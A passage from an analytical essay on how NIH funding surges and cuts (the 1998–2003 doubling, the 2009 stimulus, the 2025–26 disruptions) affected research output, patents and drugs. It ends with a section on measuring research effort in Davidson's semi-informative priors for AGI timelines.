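Replacement money probably doesn't explain the whole gap between $1.7 million and $100,000 a paper, since rejected applicants would have had to replace 94 percent of the grant. The university figure of $100,000 is likely to be too low, because universities with strong researchers both attract more money and publish more. Jacob and Lefgren's figure of $1.7 million comes from projects near the funding line, mostly before the doubling, and some of the rejected applicants will have revised their proposals and won the next year.

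Studies of other funders give similar numbers. *The Long Term Effect of Research Grants on the Scientific Output* (2021), a study of professors in Luxembourg, describes its results as consistent with earlier findings of one or two additional papers per grant. It also reports that the increase disappears about five years after a professor receives the money, though those who moved into better journals tended to stay there.

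Jacob and Lefgren compare having a grant with not having one, but much of the doubling went into larger grants and second grants for the same laboratory. *Research groups* cites an analysis by Berg, in which a laboratory's output rose with its NIH funding up to about $750,000 a year and then declined. *Big Science vs. Little Science* reports no such plateau in Canada, where grants are much smaller, but differences in funding accounted for at most 28 percent of the variation in researchers' impact. Neither comparison isolates the effect of money, because good scientists attract more of it and some large laboratories do expensive work that leads to few papers. These comparisons still give some reason to think the doubling would have produced more papers if NIH had spread the money more widely.

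### First grants before and during the doubling

In the working paper *Does more money lead to more innovation?*, Lerchenmueller (2018) tested the effect of the doubling itself and concluded that it made new grant holders less productive. He compared 2,051 scientists who won their first R01 in 1995–97 with 2,868 who won theirs in 2001–03. He chose first-time winners because they could hardly time their applications to the budget. They had been publishing for about 8.5 years on average, so a scientist who was ready in 1996 would not have waited until 2001.

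Lerchenmueller compared each winner with scientists of the same sex who had some other NIH grant but no R01 yet, and whose past papers, citations, novelty and institution fell into the same fifth of the distribution. He found about two matches for each winner, which brought the sample to 14,547. He then counted papers over the next five years and citations per paper. Librarians assign subject terms to every medical paper, and he measured novelty as the share of pairs of terms on a scientist's papers that had never appeared together before, giving more weight to papers in influential journals.

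He used a difference-in-differences estimate, measuring how far R01 winners were ahead of their comparison group in each period and then how much that lead had changed. With controls for field, experience and earlier grants, the lead shrank by 14 percent for papers, 16 percent for citations and 9 percent for novelty.

Lerchenmueller describes these results as declines in output, but his table of averages shows something different. The figures below convert his averages, which are in logarithms, into percentage changes between the two periods. The last column differs slightly from his main results because it leaves out the controls.

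| Over the next five years | R01 winners | Comparison scientists | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | +4% | +19% | −12% |
| Citations per paper | 0% | +19% | −16% |
| Novelty | −16% | −10% | −8% |

The later winners published slightly more than the earlier ones, and other scientists cited their papers just as often. The typical winner published about 18 papers in the first period and 19 in the second, while the typical comparison scientist published 5 and then 6. Winners stayed about 13 papers ahead, but the ratio of their output to the comparison group's fell from 3.5 to 3.0, only because the comparison group improved. The later sample also had 40 percent more winners, so together they published roughly 45 percent more papers.

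Novelty fell among both the winners and the other scientists. Part of the decline is probably mechanical, since each year's papers use up some of the pairs that had never appeared before.

Lerchenmueller's explanation is that easier money makes scientists more cautious. NIH ranks proposals against one another, so whether a risky proposal is the better choice depends on what share NIH funds. A scientist might have a choice between a safe proposal that always beats 80 percent of the others and a risky one that has an even chance of beating 95 percent or only 40 percent. If NIH funds the top tenth, the safe proposal is never funded and the risky one is funded half the time. If it funds the top third, the safe proposal is always funded and the risky one still only half the time.

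He tested this against other explanations. If NIH had used the extra money to fund weaker scientists, the later winners should have had weaker records, but past papers, citations and novelty predicted who won an R01 about equally well in both periods. He would expect weaker projects to lower results for everyone, but the relative decline was 1.7 to 3 times larger among scientists in the top fifth than among the rest. This is reasonable evidence against a fall in the quality of the winners, though it doesn't rule out weaker proposals from people with good records.

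He also considered whether NIH had become more risk-averse. After the doubling, winners' papers were still more novel and more often cited than the comparison group's, which he took as a sign that NIH was still choosing innovative work. But their lead had shrunk on both measures, so NIH may still have become somewhat more cautious.

A larger problem with his own explanation is that competition doesn't seem to have eased much for the scientists he studied. He cites a rise of about a third in funding rates for project grants, to over 35 percent, but Hur and colleagues give 29 percent for 1995–98 and 30 percent for 2003. For first-time R01 applicants, Freeman and Van Reenen's figures show the rate falling slightly between 1998 and 2003. Competition may have eased a little between 1995 and 1998, but that was before the doubling money arrived.

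Another possible explanation is timing. The five years after a first grant in 2001–03 ran until 2006–08, so the later winners did much of their work during the hard landing, when they had to write more proposals to keep their laboratories open. The comparison group was mostly postdocs and other junior scientists on training grants, who had no laboratories to keep open. A study that ends in 2008 can't easily separate the effects of the boom and its end.

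The comparison scientists may also have benefited from the doubling, because they had NIH money and many worked in laboratories whose budgets were growing. If the doubling raised everyone's output, a difference in differences removes the shared gain and measures only the gap between the groups. Lerchenmueller acknowledges that the larger budget could have affected scientists without R01s. He argues that they did somewhat worse after the doubling, which would make his estimates too small, but his averages show that their papers and citations rose.

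More fundamentally, the comparison probably reflects mostly the difference between running a laboratory and working in someone else's. Lerchenmueller estimates that before the doubling, scientists with a first R01 published 2.6 times as many papers as matched scientists, whereas Jacob and Lefgren found a gain of 7 percent for R01s in general. NIH also changed who belonged to each group. In 1998 it abolished the R29, a smaller grant for new investigators, so scientists who would once have held an R29 and counted as comparisons became more likely to apply for R01s.

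Another of his results is more useful for estimating an elasticity. Among first-time winners, an extra $100,000 a year went with 6 percent more papers, 3 percent more citations per paper and no more novelty. The average grant was about $300,000 a year, so

ln 1.06 ÷ ln 1.33 = 0.2

This assumes that larger grants went to projects that would otherwise have produced as many papers as the rest.

### Papers per postdoc

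Hur and colleagues used surveys of 3,664 postdocs from 1995, 2001 and 2003 to compare biomedical postdocs with those in other fields. They found no significant change in the number of papers each person had published in the previous five years. But biomedical postdocs had spent about six months longer in their current post than expected from the trend in other fields.

The finding of "no significant change" is consistent with anything from a 3 percent fall in papers per postdoc to a 23 percent rise, with a central estimate of a 9 percent increase. NIH spending grew by 70 percent relative to other federal research, so the implied elasticity is about 0.17, with a range from −0.05 to 0.39. If papers per postdoc did stay the same, postdocs' total output grew only as fast as their number.

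Permanent residents (immigrants with green cards) were an exception. Their papers rose by 44 percent without a significant change in the time they spent as postdocs. Hur and colleagues think immigrants have stronger incentives to publish and go through more selection before they settle in the country. The result may be partly chance, because it is based on 492 people and temporary visa holders, who should have similar incentives, showed no significant gain.

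The surveys also came too early to show much. A postdoc who answered in 2001 counted papers going back to 1996, well before most of the money arrived. The surveys covered only people with American doctorates, which leaves out many of the foreign-trained postdocs whom laboratories hired during the doubling.

### Patents over decades

Companies can take many years to use a discovery, and the company that uses it may have no connection with the scientist who made it. Li, Azoulay and Sampat, in *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research*, traced patents linked to NIH grants over 27 years. According to Sampat, 8 percent of grants led directly to a patent, while 31 percent produced articles that a company's patent later cited, so counting only grant holders' own patents would miss most of the connections.

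Links like these don't show that the money caused the patents, because NIH may spend more in fields where companies are already making progress. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, addressed this problem by finding research areas that received extra money for reasons unrelated to their promise. A review panel scores applications on one kind of science, such as bacterial disease, but the applications then compete for money within an institute that covers one group of diseases. Suppose a panel gives the same scores to two sets of applications, one for the cancer institute and one for the allergy institute. If the allergy institute has more money left for applications with those scores, it will fund more of them.

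They then looked for patents citing papers on related topics, regardless of who wrote the papers or how long the patent took. An extra $10 million of NIH funding led to 2.7 more private-sector patents (2.3 in an earlier version of the paper). About half of the effect came from patents on diseases outside the funding institute's main area. This method includes benefits to other scientists and companies that Jacob and Lefgren's comparison leaves out.

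Compared with steady growth, NIH received an extra $48 billion, about three and a half times its 1998 budget. At 2.7 patents per $10 million, that would mean about 13,000 patents. This estimate is probably too high, because the rate measures the effect of a little more money for one small area when the rest of the system stays the same. The doubling changed the whole system by raising wages across biology, filling new buildings and leading to a hard landing.

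The evidence that NIH funding increases drug development is weaker for later stages of testing. Sampat describes a study by Blume-Kohout that compared NIH funding for 67 disease categories with the number of drugs entering clinical trials between 1975 and 2006. More funding was associated with many more early trials, but the study found no robust effect on the large late-stage trials that drugs must usually pass before approval. Companies decide whether to pay for late-stage trials, and they also respond to the size of the market.

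### The cost of changing direction

A government may want more research on a particular disease as well as more research overall. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much NIH has to pay scientists to change topic, using their responses to calls for proposals on subjects NIH had chosen. According to the abstract of his 2018 draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), shifting a scientist's topic by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", takes four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

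Scientists therefore mostly use extra money to continue their existing lines of research. This fits Lerchenmueller's finding that larger grants didn't make research more novel. The doubling let scientists choose most of their topics, which avoided the cost of redirecting them but gave them little reason to try something different.

Myers also measured how much grants add to scientists' output. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but who had different chances of winning because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. In LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), he reports that winners published more and moved closer to NIH's chosen topics, but that both effects faded after four to five years. He also found that targeted grants were more productive than ordinary ones, and this added productivity might repay their extra cost. Sampat notes that the advantage disappears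 once Myers controls for the scientist and the field, so it probably comes from who applies.

### Drugs that rest on marginal grants

In 2025, when the Trump administration proposed cutting NIH by 40 percent, Pierre Azoulay, Matthew Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat asked what such a cut would have done in the past. Clancy explains in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* that they used review scores to identify the bottom 40 percent of grants from 1980 to 2007, which a smaller NIH would not have made. They then checked whether patents on drugs approved between 2000 and 2023 cited research from those grants. Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025) gives the number of drugs as 557.

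The exercise is relevant to the doubling because the two changes in funding are about the same size. An NIH that was 40 percent smaller would have to grow by 67 percent to reach its actual size, and the doubling raised the real budget by 66 percent. But the exercise removes the money for 27 years, while the doubling added it in five years.

Sampat reports that 59 percent of the drugs had a patent citing NIH-funded work, and 51.4 percent had one citing a publication from a grant that the smaller NIH would not have made. Fierce Biotech's *'Alternative history' of the NIH* lists the leukaemia drug Gleevec and the HIV drug Truvada among those affected.

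The second figure is so close to the first largely because of arithmetic. If 40 percent of NIH-funded papers came from the grants at risk, and a drug's patents cited five NIH-funded papers at random, the chance that at least one came from an at-risk grant would be 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92 percent. Only about 12 percent of the drugs meet a stricter test, that at least a quarter of the publications their patents cited would have lost their funding.

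A citation also doesn't prove that the drug depended on the paper. Another laboratory might have made the same discovery later, or another funder might have paid for it. On the other hand, the study covers only small-molecule drugs, whose patents the US drug regulator lists. It leaves out vaccines, most biological drugs, and improvements in surgery or prevention that involve no patent.

The study suggests that grants with weaker scores still produced useful work. This matters for a surge because an expanding agency has to fund proposals it would otherwise have rejected. Sampat cites research by Li and Agha showing that better scores predict more papers, highly cited papers and patents. But when Fang and colleagues reanalysed the same data, they found that scores predicted much less among applications close to the funding line. A moderate expansion may therefore lose little by funding weaker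 projects, even if a very large one would lose more.

Other recent work is harder to apply to the doubling. *Cutting the NIH* (Cutler and Glaeser, 2025) projects an $8 trillion cost to health from future cuts. Sampat also describes a 2025 paper in which Chandra and Xu find that the same scientists are more productive at some institutions than at others. If so, the return on a surge depends partly on which institutions get the money.

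### Small gains in papers and large gains in health

An extra 10 percent of funding seems to have gone with only 1 or 2 percent more papers within about five years. That would be compatible with a large benefit from the doubling even if the long-run elasticity were no higher, because an elasticity compares percentages. The return on an extra dollar is

return on an extra dollar = elasticity × average return per dollar

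Suppose, for illustration, that medical research produces $10 of health benefits for every dollar spent. With an elasticity of 0.2, each extra dollar would produce $2 of benefits. That is far below the average return but more than the cost, so the government would be right to spend the money.

The delay between funding and results can add to the gap. A postdoc hired in 1999 might publish her first important paper in 2003, a company might cite it in a patent in 2008, and a drug might reach patients in 2018. A study that stops after five years includes only the paper. It also counts the cost of training beginners but not their later work, and the full cost of a new building against only its first few years of use.

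The long-run studies do not, however, prove that elasticities rise with time. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues report patents per dollar, and the study of a smaller NIH reports the share of drugs linked to at-risk grants. To convert either figure into an elasticity, one would need to know the percentage change in total patents or drugs if the whole budget had changed. The main reasons to expect a higher long-run elasticity still concern the supply of researchers and laboratories.

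No study isolates the total effect of the doubling, because nobody can observe the same years without it. National counts of research output also reflect the growth of journals, industry and foreign science, while comparisons between groups of scientists miss any effect the doubling had on both groups. Studies of patents and drugs cover a long enough period but don't separate out the effect of the money that arrived between 1998 and 2003.

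Sampat judges that the effects of the doubling were "mixed, at best". He credits it with a dramatic expansion of biomedical research and the hiring of many young scientists, but criticizes the scramble for grants and jobs that followed. He also thinks NIH missed a chance to reform how it chooses projects. His instinct is that the doubling did not help innovative research, though he concedes that it is difficult to know what would have happened without it.

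Sampat also suggests a better test, based on NIH institutes that Congress created over the objections of NIH leaders, for political reasons that had little to do with scientific opportunity. If those institutes brought extra money to their diseases, researchers could compare the results over decades with those for other diseases. This would measure the effect of lasting increases, but not the drawbacks of raising the whole budget at once, since the new institutes could recruit scientists from the rest of biology.

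The table gives the elasticity of output with respect to funding wherever it can be calculated from the published figures. All three numerical estimates are for papers and cover about five years.

| Study | Source of variation | Unit | Time horizon | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sachs | Faster NIH growth after 1998 | US papers on neurons | About 6 years | 0.1 |
| Freeman and Van Reenen | NIH growth relative to other fields | Share of US articles | 10 years | Well below 1 |
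| Jacob and Lefgren | Review scores near the funding line | One applicant | 5 years | |
| Lerchenmueller, timing of first R01 | Before or late in the doubling | One scientist | 5 years | |
| Lerchenmueller, size of first R01 | Larger or smaller grants | One scientist | 5 years | 0.2 |
| Hur and colleagues | Biomedical or other field, before and during the doubling | One postdoc | Up to 5 years | 0.17 (−0.05 to 0.39) |
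| Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues | Accidental windfalls | Research area | No fixed limit | |
| Myers | Calls for proposals and unrelated budget limits | One scientist | 4 to 5 years | |
| Clancy and co-authors | Hypothetical 40 percent cut | One drug | Up to 43 years | |

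## 2009 to 2026: later surges and cuts

In February 2009, after five years of nearly flat budgets, NIH received an extra $10.4 billion from the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, the stimulus law Congress passed during the recession. NIH had two years to spend the money, which added about 17 percent to its regular budget each year. That was roughly the size of one year's increase during the doubling, but this time the end date was known in advance.

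### The 2009 stimulus

Larson and colleagues found in their model that when an agency pays its grants in instalments, a one-year increase can leave it with nothing for new awards the next year. NIH mostly avoided this by choosing work that the stimulus could pay for. *Project Selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2014) counts $8.97 billion in stimulus grants to outside institutions. Of this, NIH spent $2.71 billion on special competitions, $1.93 billion on supplements to existing grants, $1.73 billion on proposals that reviewers had already rated well but NIH could not afford, and $2.31 billion on continuing payments to stimulus projects.

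The deadline limited what scientists could do with the money. An official who helped write one call for proposals told The Rheumatologist that the call discouraged clinical trials, because a trial usually needs 18 months of design and approval before the first patient can enrol.

Congressional auditors found that the stimulus money paid for about one full-time position per grant, across 21,500 grants, according to The Scientist. If each position lasted two years, each year of work cost about $209,000, close to the $200,000 that Romer had assumed for employing and equipping a researcher. But the auditors' count can't show how many of these people would have had research jobs anyway. Most of the investigators who received stimulus money already held other NIH grants.

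Park and colleagues studied the quality of marginal projects by looking at proposals that NIH had first turned down and would not have funded without the stimulus. Scientists had written these proposals before they knew about the stimulus. Park and colleagues compared 2,790 of these projects with 9,866 that NIH funded from its regular budget under the same calls for proposals. For each project, they counted the papers and the citations to its most-cited paper, then divided both by the project's cost.

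The stimulus projects' best papers received 13.8 percent fewer citations per dollar. The projects also produced about 9 percent fewer papers per dollar, though this difference could be due to chance. Among R01s, the gap was 19 percent. Stimulus projects were 2.2 percentage points less likely to produce a paper in the top 5 percent by citations, but no more likely to produce nothing.

These results give an estimate of one step between funding and results. If the stimulus projects represent the extra dollars and the regular projects the average ones, dividing the stimulus projects' output per dollar by the regular projects' gives an elasticity of 0.86 for citations, 0.91 for all papers and 0.81 for papers from R01s. So NIH could fund projects well past its usual cut-off, adding 28 percent to the number in this sample, without a large fall in quality.

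The elasticity of the whole chain must be lower. Both groups paid the same wages and prices, so comparing them leaves out any increase in wages and prices that the stimulus caused. Park and colleagues also credit a grant with every paper that acknowledges it, even those the laboratory would have written without it. Jacob and Lefgren's unsuccessful applicants published about 14 papers each in five years, which suggests that laboratories would have written many of the credited papers anyway.

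An opposite bias is possible because at least one institute asked applicants to fit projects planned for four or five years into two, which could have reduced their output even if the ideas were just as good. The later start of the stimulus projects is a less likely explanation, since the gaps remained when Park and colleagues compared only projects that began in the same five months.

The stimulus also came at a good time for hiring. The recession reduced university endowments and private research funding, and drug companies' research spending had stopped growing after 2007 (Garrison and Deschamps 2014, *NIH research funding and early career physician scientists*). NIH was competing with fewer other employers than in 1999, so the same increase in a strong economy would probably have raised pay more.

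### The squeeze to 2015

NIH's regular budget fell slightly in 2011 and 2012 and then by 5 percent in 2013, to $29.3 billion. Most of the 2013 cut came from the sequester, a set of automatic reductions across the federal government that took $1.553 billion from NIH. By 2015, the agency's purchasing power was 22 percent below its 2003 peak, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Wahls (2018), in *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding*, reports that the number of scientists applying for research project grants grew by nearly half over the same period, from about 60,000 in the five years to 2003 to slightly under 90,000 in the five years to 2015. The number who won at least one stayed at about 27,500, so an applicant's chance of winning any grant in a five-year period fell from about 46 percent to 31 percent.

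NIH could support as many scientists from 2011 to 2015 as from 1999 to 2003, despite a 22 percent loss of purchasing power, because its average budget was nearly the same in both periods. In 2024 prices, it averaged $41.0 billion a year in the first period and $40.6 billion in the second. The first period includes the early years of the doubling, when the budget was much smaller than in 2003. The main change was that 30,000 more people wanted grants. The doubling had helped to train and attract them, and most stayed when the money stopped growing.

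Physicians who do research responded differently, since they can earn a good living by treating patients and have less reason to wait for a grant. Garrison and Deschamps found that first R01s and equivalent grants to people with only a medical degree rose from 228 in 1996 to 299 in 2000, then fell to 243 by 2011. Their applications for individual postdoctoral fellowships fell by almost half between 2005 and 2011, while applications from PhD scientists fell less sharply. Medical students' plans also followed the budget. The share of new students with a strong interest in research rose from 9.4 percent in 1997 to 13.1 percent in 2005.

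A slower doubling planned in the same years also tested the advice to grow budgets gradually. In 2006 President Bush proposed doubling the budgets of three agencies that fund the physical sciences over ten years, and in 2007 Congress authorised increases that would double them in seven. By 2015 these budgets had grown by only 33 percent, from $9.8 billion to $13.1 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Analysis of Efforts to Double Federal Funding*. At that pace, doubling would take more than 21 years. Bush's timetable would have brought them to about $18.4 billion by 2015, so they received 38 percent of the planned increase. Some supporters began asking for "sustained and predictable" funding instead of a doubling.

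The physical sciences never had a boom, so they had no crash comparable to the one at NIH. But they also received much less money than promised in the plan. NIH supporters who wanted to take the money quickly in 1998 could cite this shortfall as evidence that they were right.

### Steadier growth after 2015

NIH's budget then grew moderately for eight years, from $30.3 billion in 2015 to $47.7 billion in 2023. By 2020 it had reached $41.7 billion, 23 percent more than in 2015 after adjusting for research inflation. The table compares this growth with the doubling, using figures from the Congressional Research Service. Real growth during the doubling is 68 percent in these figures, slightly more than Freeman and Van Reenen's 66 percent, because they are based on a later version of the BRDPI.

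| | 1998 to 2003 | 2015 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in nominal dollars | 99% | 57% |
| Growth in real dollars (BRDPI) | 68% | 27% |
| Real growth per year | 10.9% | 3.0% |
| Largest nominal increase in one year | 16.5% | 8.8% |
| Real change in the three years afterwards | −6.8% | −8.7% |

Berg finds that success rates stayed close to 20 percent throughout the later growth. Moderate increases kept competition from getting worse but didn't undo the effects of the earlier boom.

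More of the money after 2015 seems to have gone to additional grants, whereas much of the doubling went to larger ones. Berg's model assumes that the average grant grows only as fast as research prices. It closely matches the actual number of new awards except between 2000 and 2006. He attributes the exception to large team projects, often costing several million dollars each, which NIH started during the doubling. These projects may also have kept success rates from rising high enough for Congress to question them. The model's better fit after 2015 suggests that NIH did not start such projects on the same scale again. If new awards grew roughly with the real budget, applications must have grown about as quickly for success rates to stay the same.

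The evidence on physicians entering research is mixed. Garrison and Ley (2022), in *Physician‐scientists in the United States at 2020*, report that more physicians received first R01s, but at a later age. Among new medical students who planned to do research, the share who wanted it to be a large part of their career rose from 42.5 percent in 2015 to 47.1 percent in 2020, mostly in the years of the largest budget increases. But interest fell among graduating students, and fewer physicians reported research as their main work. Students who enter while the budget is growing may therefore give up research before they finish training.

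In May 2017 NIH director Francis Collins announced a limit on the grant support one scientist could hold, equivalent to three R01 grants, so that NIH could support more laboratories. He expected the limit to free enough money for about 1,600 new awards. According to Wahls, a scientist's first R01 is associated with about five papers over its term, and a third with only about one more. These figures compare different scientists, so they don't isolate the effect of the money. A month after announcing the limit, NIH replaced it with a plan to fund up to 2,000 additional investigators over five years.

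The growth ended more gently than the doubling had. Under the formula used for the hard landing, an agency whose budget stops growing would make 14 percent fewer new awards if the budget had been growing by 5 percent a year, and 34 percent fewer if it had been growing by 15 percent. In 2024 the NIH budget fell by 0.8 percent and the success rate was still 19 percent. The disruption of 2025 makes it impossible to tell how the slowdown alone would have continued.

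### Money for Alzheimer's disease

Congress directed part of the new money to Alzheimer's disease. It has mostly let NIH choose among diseases, and in December 2014 it declined to set an amount for Alzheimer's, warning of a "dangerous precedent" that could politicise the review of proposals. But it said it expected a significant part of that year's increase for the National Institute on Aging to go to the disease. Since then, Congress has specified amounts for particular programmes more often. For 2026 it added another $100 million for Alzheimer's and related dementias, including $90 million through the National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke.

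A surge in funding for one disease could show how easily researchers change fields, but the available evidence is mostly about how the National Institute on Aging managed the money. Berg reports that as the institute's budget grew rapidly, it converted some R01s into grants that it paid for in full at the start. This can prevent the funding swings caused by paying grants in instalments.

Suppose the imaginary agency makes 25 new four-year grants a year, each costing one unit a year, from a budget of 100, and its budget then rises permanently to 120. If it pays all its grants in instalments, it will make 45 new awards in the first year, 25 in each of the next three, and 45 again in the fifth. If it uses the extra 20 units to pay for additional grants in full upfront, it can make 30 awards every year. Both methods produce 120 awards over the first four years, but the second gives applicants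 the same chance each year.

### Cuts and delays in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration tried to reduce NIH spending through Congress and by changing how the agency awards grants. For fiscal 2026 it requested $27.9 billion, a 40.6 percent cut, close to the one examined in Clancy and his co-authors' study of a smaller NIH. Congress instead appropriated $47.5 billion, 1 percent more than in 2025. For 2027 the administration proposed a $5 billion cut. Congress had not yet approved it when BioSpace published *Almost every new drug approved from 2010-24 had NIH backing*.

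A 40 percent cut in one year would have forced NIH to break promises to existing grant holders, unless it found the money elsewhere. With a budget of 59 and commitments of 75, the imaginary agency could not have paid for its existing grants even if it had made no new ones. NIH estimated that the request would support 4,312 new research grants, compared with 10,086 in 2024. The administration also wanted to limit universities' overhead to 15 percent of a grant's direct costs, but a federal court blocked this and Congress kept the existing rules.

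NIH's budget hardly changed in these two years, but it became much less predictable for laboratories. By 10 April 2026 the government had terminated 1,392 NIH grants with $539 million still unspent, according to the Congressional Research Service. It had terminated or suspended many others and later reinstated them. In the 13 years before January 2025, NIH ended fewer than six grants partway through. The $539 million is only about 1 percent of one year's budget, but every other grant holder learned from the terminations that NIH might not pay their remaining instalments.

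Delays affected many more laboratories. Between February and June 2025, NIH committed $8 billion less than in the same months of 2024. The Government Accountability Office concluded that the health department had broken the law by withholding the money. According to the AAMC, NIH then awarded nearly 7,700 new and competing grants in the last three months of the fiscal year and spent its full budget. A government shutdown began on 1 October. By the end of November, NIH had committed about 5 percent of what it had by that date in either of the previous two years.

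By the end of March 2026, the number of new and competing awards was 54 percent lower than at the same point in 2024. By the end of September, it was only 2 percent below the 2024 total. Annual totals therefore don't show most of this disruption. A laboratory whose grant arrived six months late might have had to lay off its staff.

In 2025, NIH made 19 percent fewer new and competing awards than in 2024, although its budget fell by only 0.6 percent. After the doubling, R01 and equivalent awards had taken three years to fall by the same percentage. The success rate for research project grants dropped from 19 to 13 percent in 2025 while applications rose by 13 percent, which implies that NIH made about 23 percent fewer of these awards. By that calculation, about two-thirds of the decline in the success rate came from fewer awards and one-third from more applications.

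### Paying for several years at once

NIH made fewer awards in 2025 mainly because it paid for more of them in full at the start. The National Institute on Aging had used this method while its budget was growing rapidly. NIH expanded its use in 2025 without a larger budget, which left less money for other new awards.

The imaginary agency has 25 units for new four-year grants each year and normally makes 25 awards. If it spends half of that money on grants it pays for in full upfront, those 12.5 units fund only about three awards. The other half still covers the first year of 12.5 grants, so the total drops from 25 to about 16. The table shows what happens if the agency keeps its budget at 100 and continues to divide the money for new awards equally between the two kinds of grant.

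| Year | Money for new awards | New awards | Grants running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| 1 | 25 | 16 | 91 |
| 2 | 38 | 23 | 89 |
| 3 | 44 | 27 | 91 |
| 4 | 47 | 29 | 96 |
| 5 | 36 | 22 | 103 |
| Long run | 40 | 25 | 100 |

The number of new awards mostly recovers in the second year, because the agency has fewer instalments to pay. In the long run it makes 25 awards a year again. But the change permanently ties up 30 units, nearly a third of a year's budget, in money already committed to future years' research. Laboratories do 30 fewer grant-years of work during the transition.

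NIH's recovery in 2026 fits this pattern, though the change was smaller than in the example. In 2024, NIH spent $964 million on competing research grants that it paid in full up front. That amount rose to an estimated $2.1 billion in 2025, then fell to $1.9 billion in 2026. The administration had wanted to use half of the money for competing research grants this way, but Congress limited the 2026 amount to the 2025 level. NIH also used the method mostly for two-year exploratory grants, which tie up less money than four-year R01s.

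Berg estimated in January 2026 that this level of up-front funding would reduce the number of new and competing grants that year by about 970, or roughly a tenth. Congress could have prevented the loss with a 4 percent larger budget, plus 2.7 percent to cover inflation. The recovery looks stronger than he expected, but the AAMC's count includes more types of grant than his model.

The number of grants NIH pays each year has become a less reliable measure of how much research it supports. The number fell from roughly 64,000 in 2024 to 56,600 in 2026, but part of the decline is an accounting effect. A grant that NIH paid in full in 2025 gets no payment in 2026, even though the scientists are still working on it.

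NIH says that paying grants in full up front gives it more flexibility, since instalments will no longer take up most of each new budget. Berg thinks this is a pretext. The administration proposed the change together with a 40 percent cut, which would be easier to make if NIH had fewer commitments. Up-front payment protects the scientists who receive it from later cuts by Congress, but in the first year some applicants miss out on grants they would otherwise have won.

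### Whether losses mirror gains

Research can shrink faster than it grows, because a laboratory can dismiss a postdoc in a month but needs years to train a replacement. Suppose a field of 100,000 scientists normally gains and loses 3,000 a year, and an interruption in funding makes another 10,000 leave. Even if the field then raises its intake by half, to 4,500 a year, the equation for the number of scientists shows that it will take six years to return to 100,000. Many of the new scientists will also have less experience than the people they replaced. The recovery would be quicker if some of those who left came back.

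Adjustment costs make a temporary cut more harmful than it appears when several budgets are averaged. If the adjustment cost is c × (change in size)², as in the model used for the hard landing, a system that loses 20 units and then regains them incurs 400c each time, or 800c in total, to return to its original size.

Purchasing power fell slowly after 2003, so there was no rapid loss of this kind and most scientists stayed. Physicians were the main exception, and their numbers fell about as easily as they had risen. How quickly researchers leave therefore seems to depend on how suddenly the money stops and on what other work they can find.

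The interruptions of 2025 were more sudden. In May NIH barred American universities from passing grant money to foreign partners through the usual arrangement, and projects waiting for their next instalment stopped until the following spring. The Economist's *America has slashed funding for biomedical science abroad* found that NIH made 38 percent fewer grants with foreign components in 2025 and 2026 than the average for the previous three years. An engineer in Genoa told the newspaper that one of his projects, a device to deliver cancer drugs, had lost up to two years. Even after payments resume, a clinical trial that has lost track of its patients may have to start again.

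According to the AAMC, universities have reduced research staff and admitted fewer graduate students, but NIH (2026) announced in October that it had made a record number of grants to early-career investigators. Both can be true, since a new investigator may win a grant while an established laboratory loses its postdocs. Publication counts won't show the effect of the cuts soon, because scientists who lost their funding in 2025 can still publish results from experiments they had already finished. Output may hold up for several years after their teams have broken up.

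## Researcher-years as a measure of effort toward AGI

People have been trying to build AGI since at least 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College marked the start of AI as a field. A forecaster who wants to learn from the decades of failure has to decide how much effort went into them. Counting calendar years gives 1960, when very few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2020, when many thousands did, while counting researcher-years gives 2020 far more. The NIH doubling shows that counting dollars can be misleading, though some forecasters would find it even easier.

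*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021) compares forecasts that measure effort in different units. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only annual figures for the inputs to AI research and the news that nobody has built AGI yet. This person knows nothing about how AI systems work or how capable they have become, so the forecast depends heavily on how they measure effort.

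### Learning from failure

Davidson treats AI research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Every failure lowers the forecaster's estimate of that chance. Under a rule proposed by the mathematician Laplace, the estimated chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2) after n failures and no successes.

If the Dartmouth researchers had applied Laplace's rule with each calendar year as a trial, they would have assigned AGI a 50 percent probability within one year and 91 percent within ten. Davidson considers this far too optimistic for an ambitious technology. In the discussion of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a shorter version of his report, he points out that the rule also gives the first trial a 50 percent chance of success whether a trial lasts a day, a year or thirty years.

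He therefore lets the forecaster choose the first trial's chance of success. If that chance is 1/N, his preferred version of the rule gives

chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures = 1/(N + n)

chance of at least one success in the next m trials = m/(N − 1 + n + m)

To choose N, he looked at comparable cases, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field has tried to build and inventions that transformed work. His central choice is 1/300 for one calendar year. There were 64 years of failure up to 2020 and 16 more years until 2036, the date he uses throughout, so the chance of AGI by then is

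16/(299 + 64 + 16) = 4.2%

The estimate depends much more on the starting guess for the first-trial chance than on the 64 years without AGI. A first-trial chance of 1/100 raises the estimate to 8.9 percent, and 1/1,000 lowers it to 1.5 percent. Without the failed years, the central guess would have given 5.1 percent for a 16-year period, so those years lowered the estimate by less than one percentage point.

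### Why Davidson counts percentage increases

Counting calendar years leaves out the growth of the field. Treating every researcher-year as a trial would include it, but Davidson rejects this because it gives implausible forecasts when a field grows exponentially. At 11 percent growth a year, the number of researchers doubles in under seven years, so about half of all the work ever done falls within the latest seven. The forecast then concentrates most of the probability in a short period, for example making AGI much more likely to arrive after 50 years of research than after 30 or 70. The forecaster would also be as confident as ever of success in the next year, even after a thousand years of exponentially growing effort had failed.

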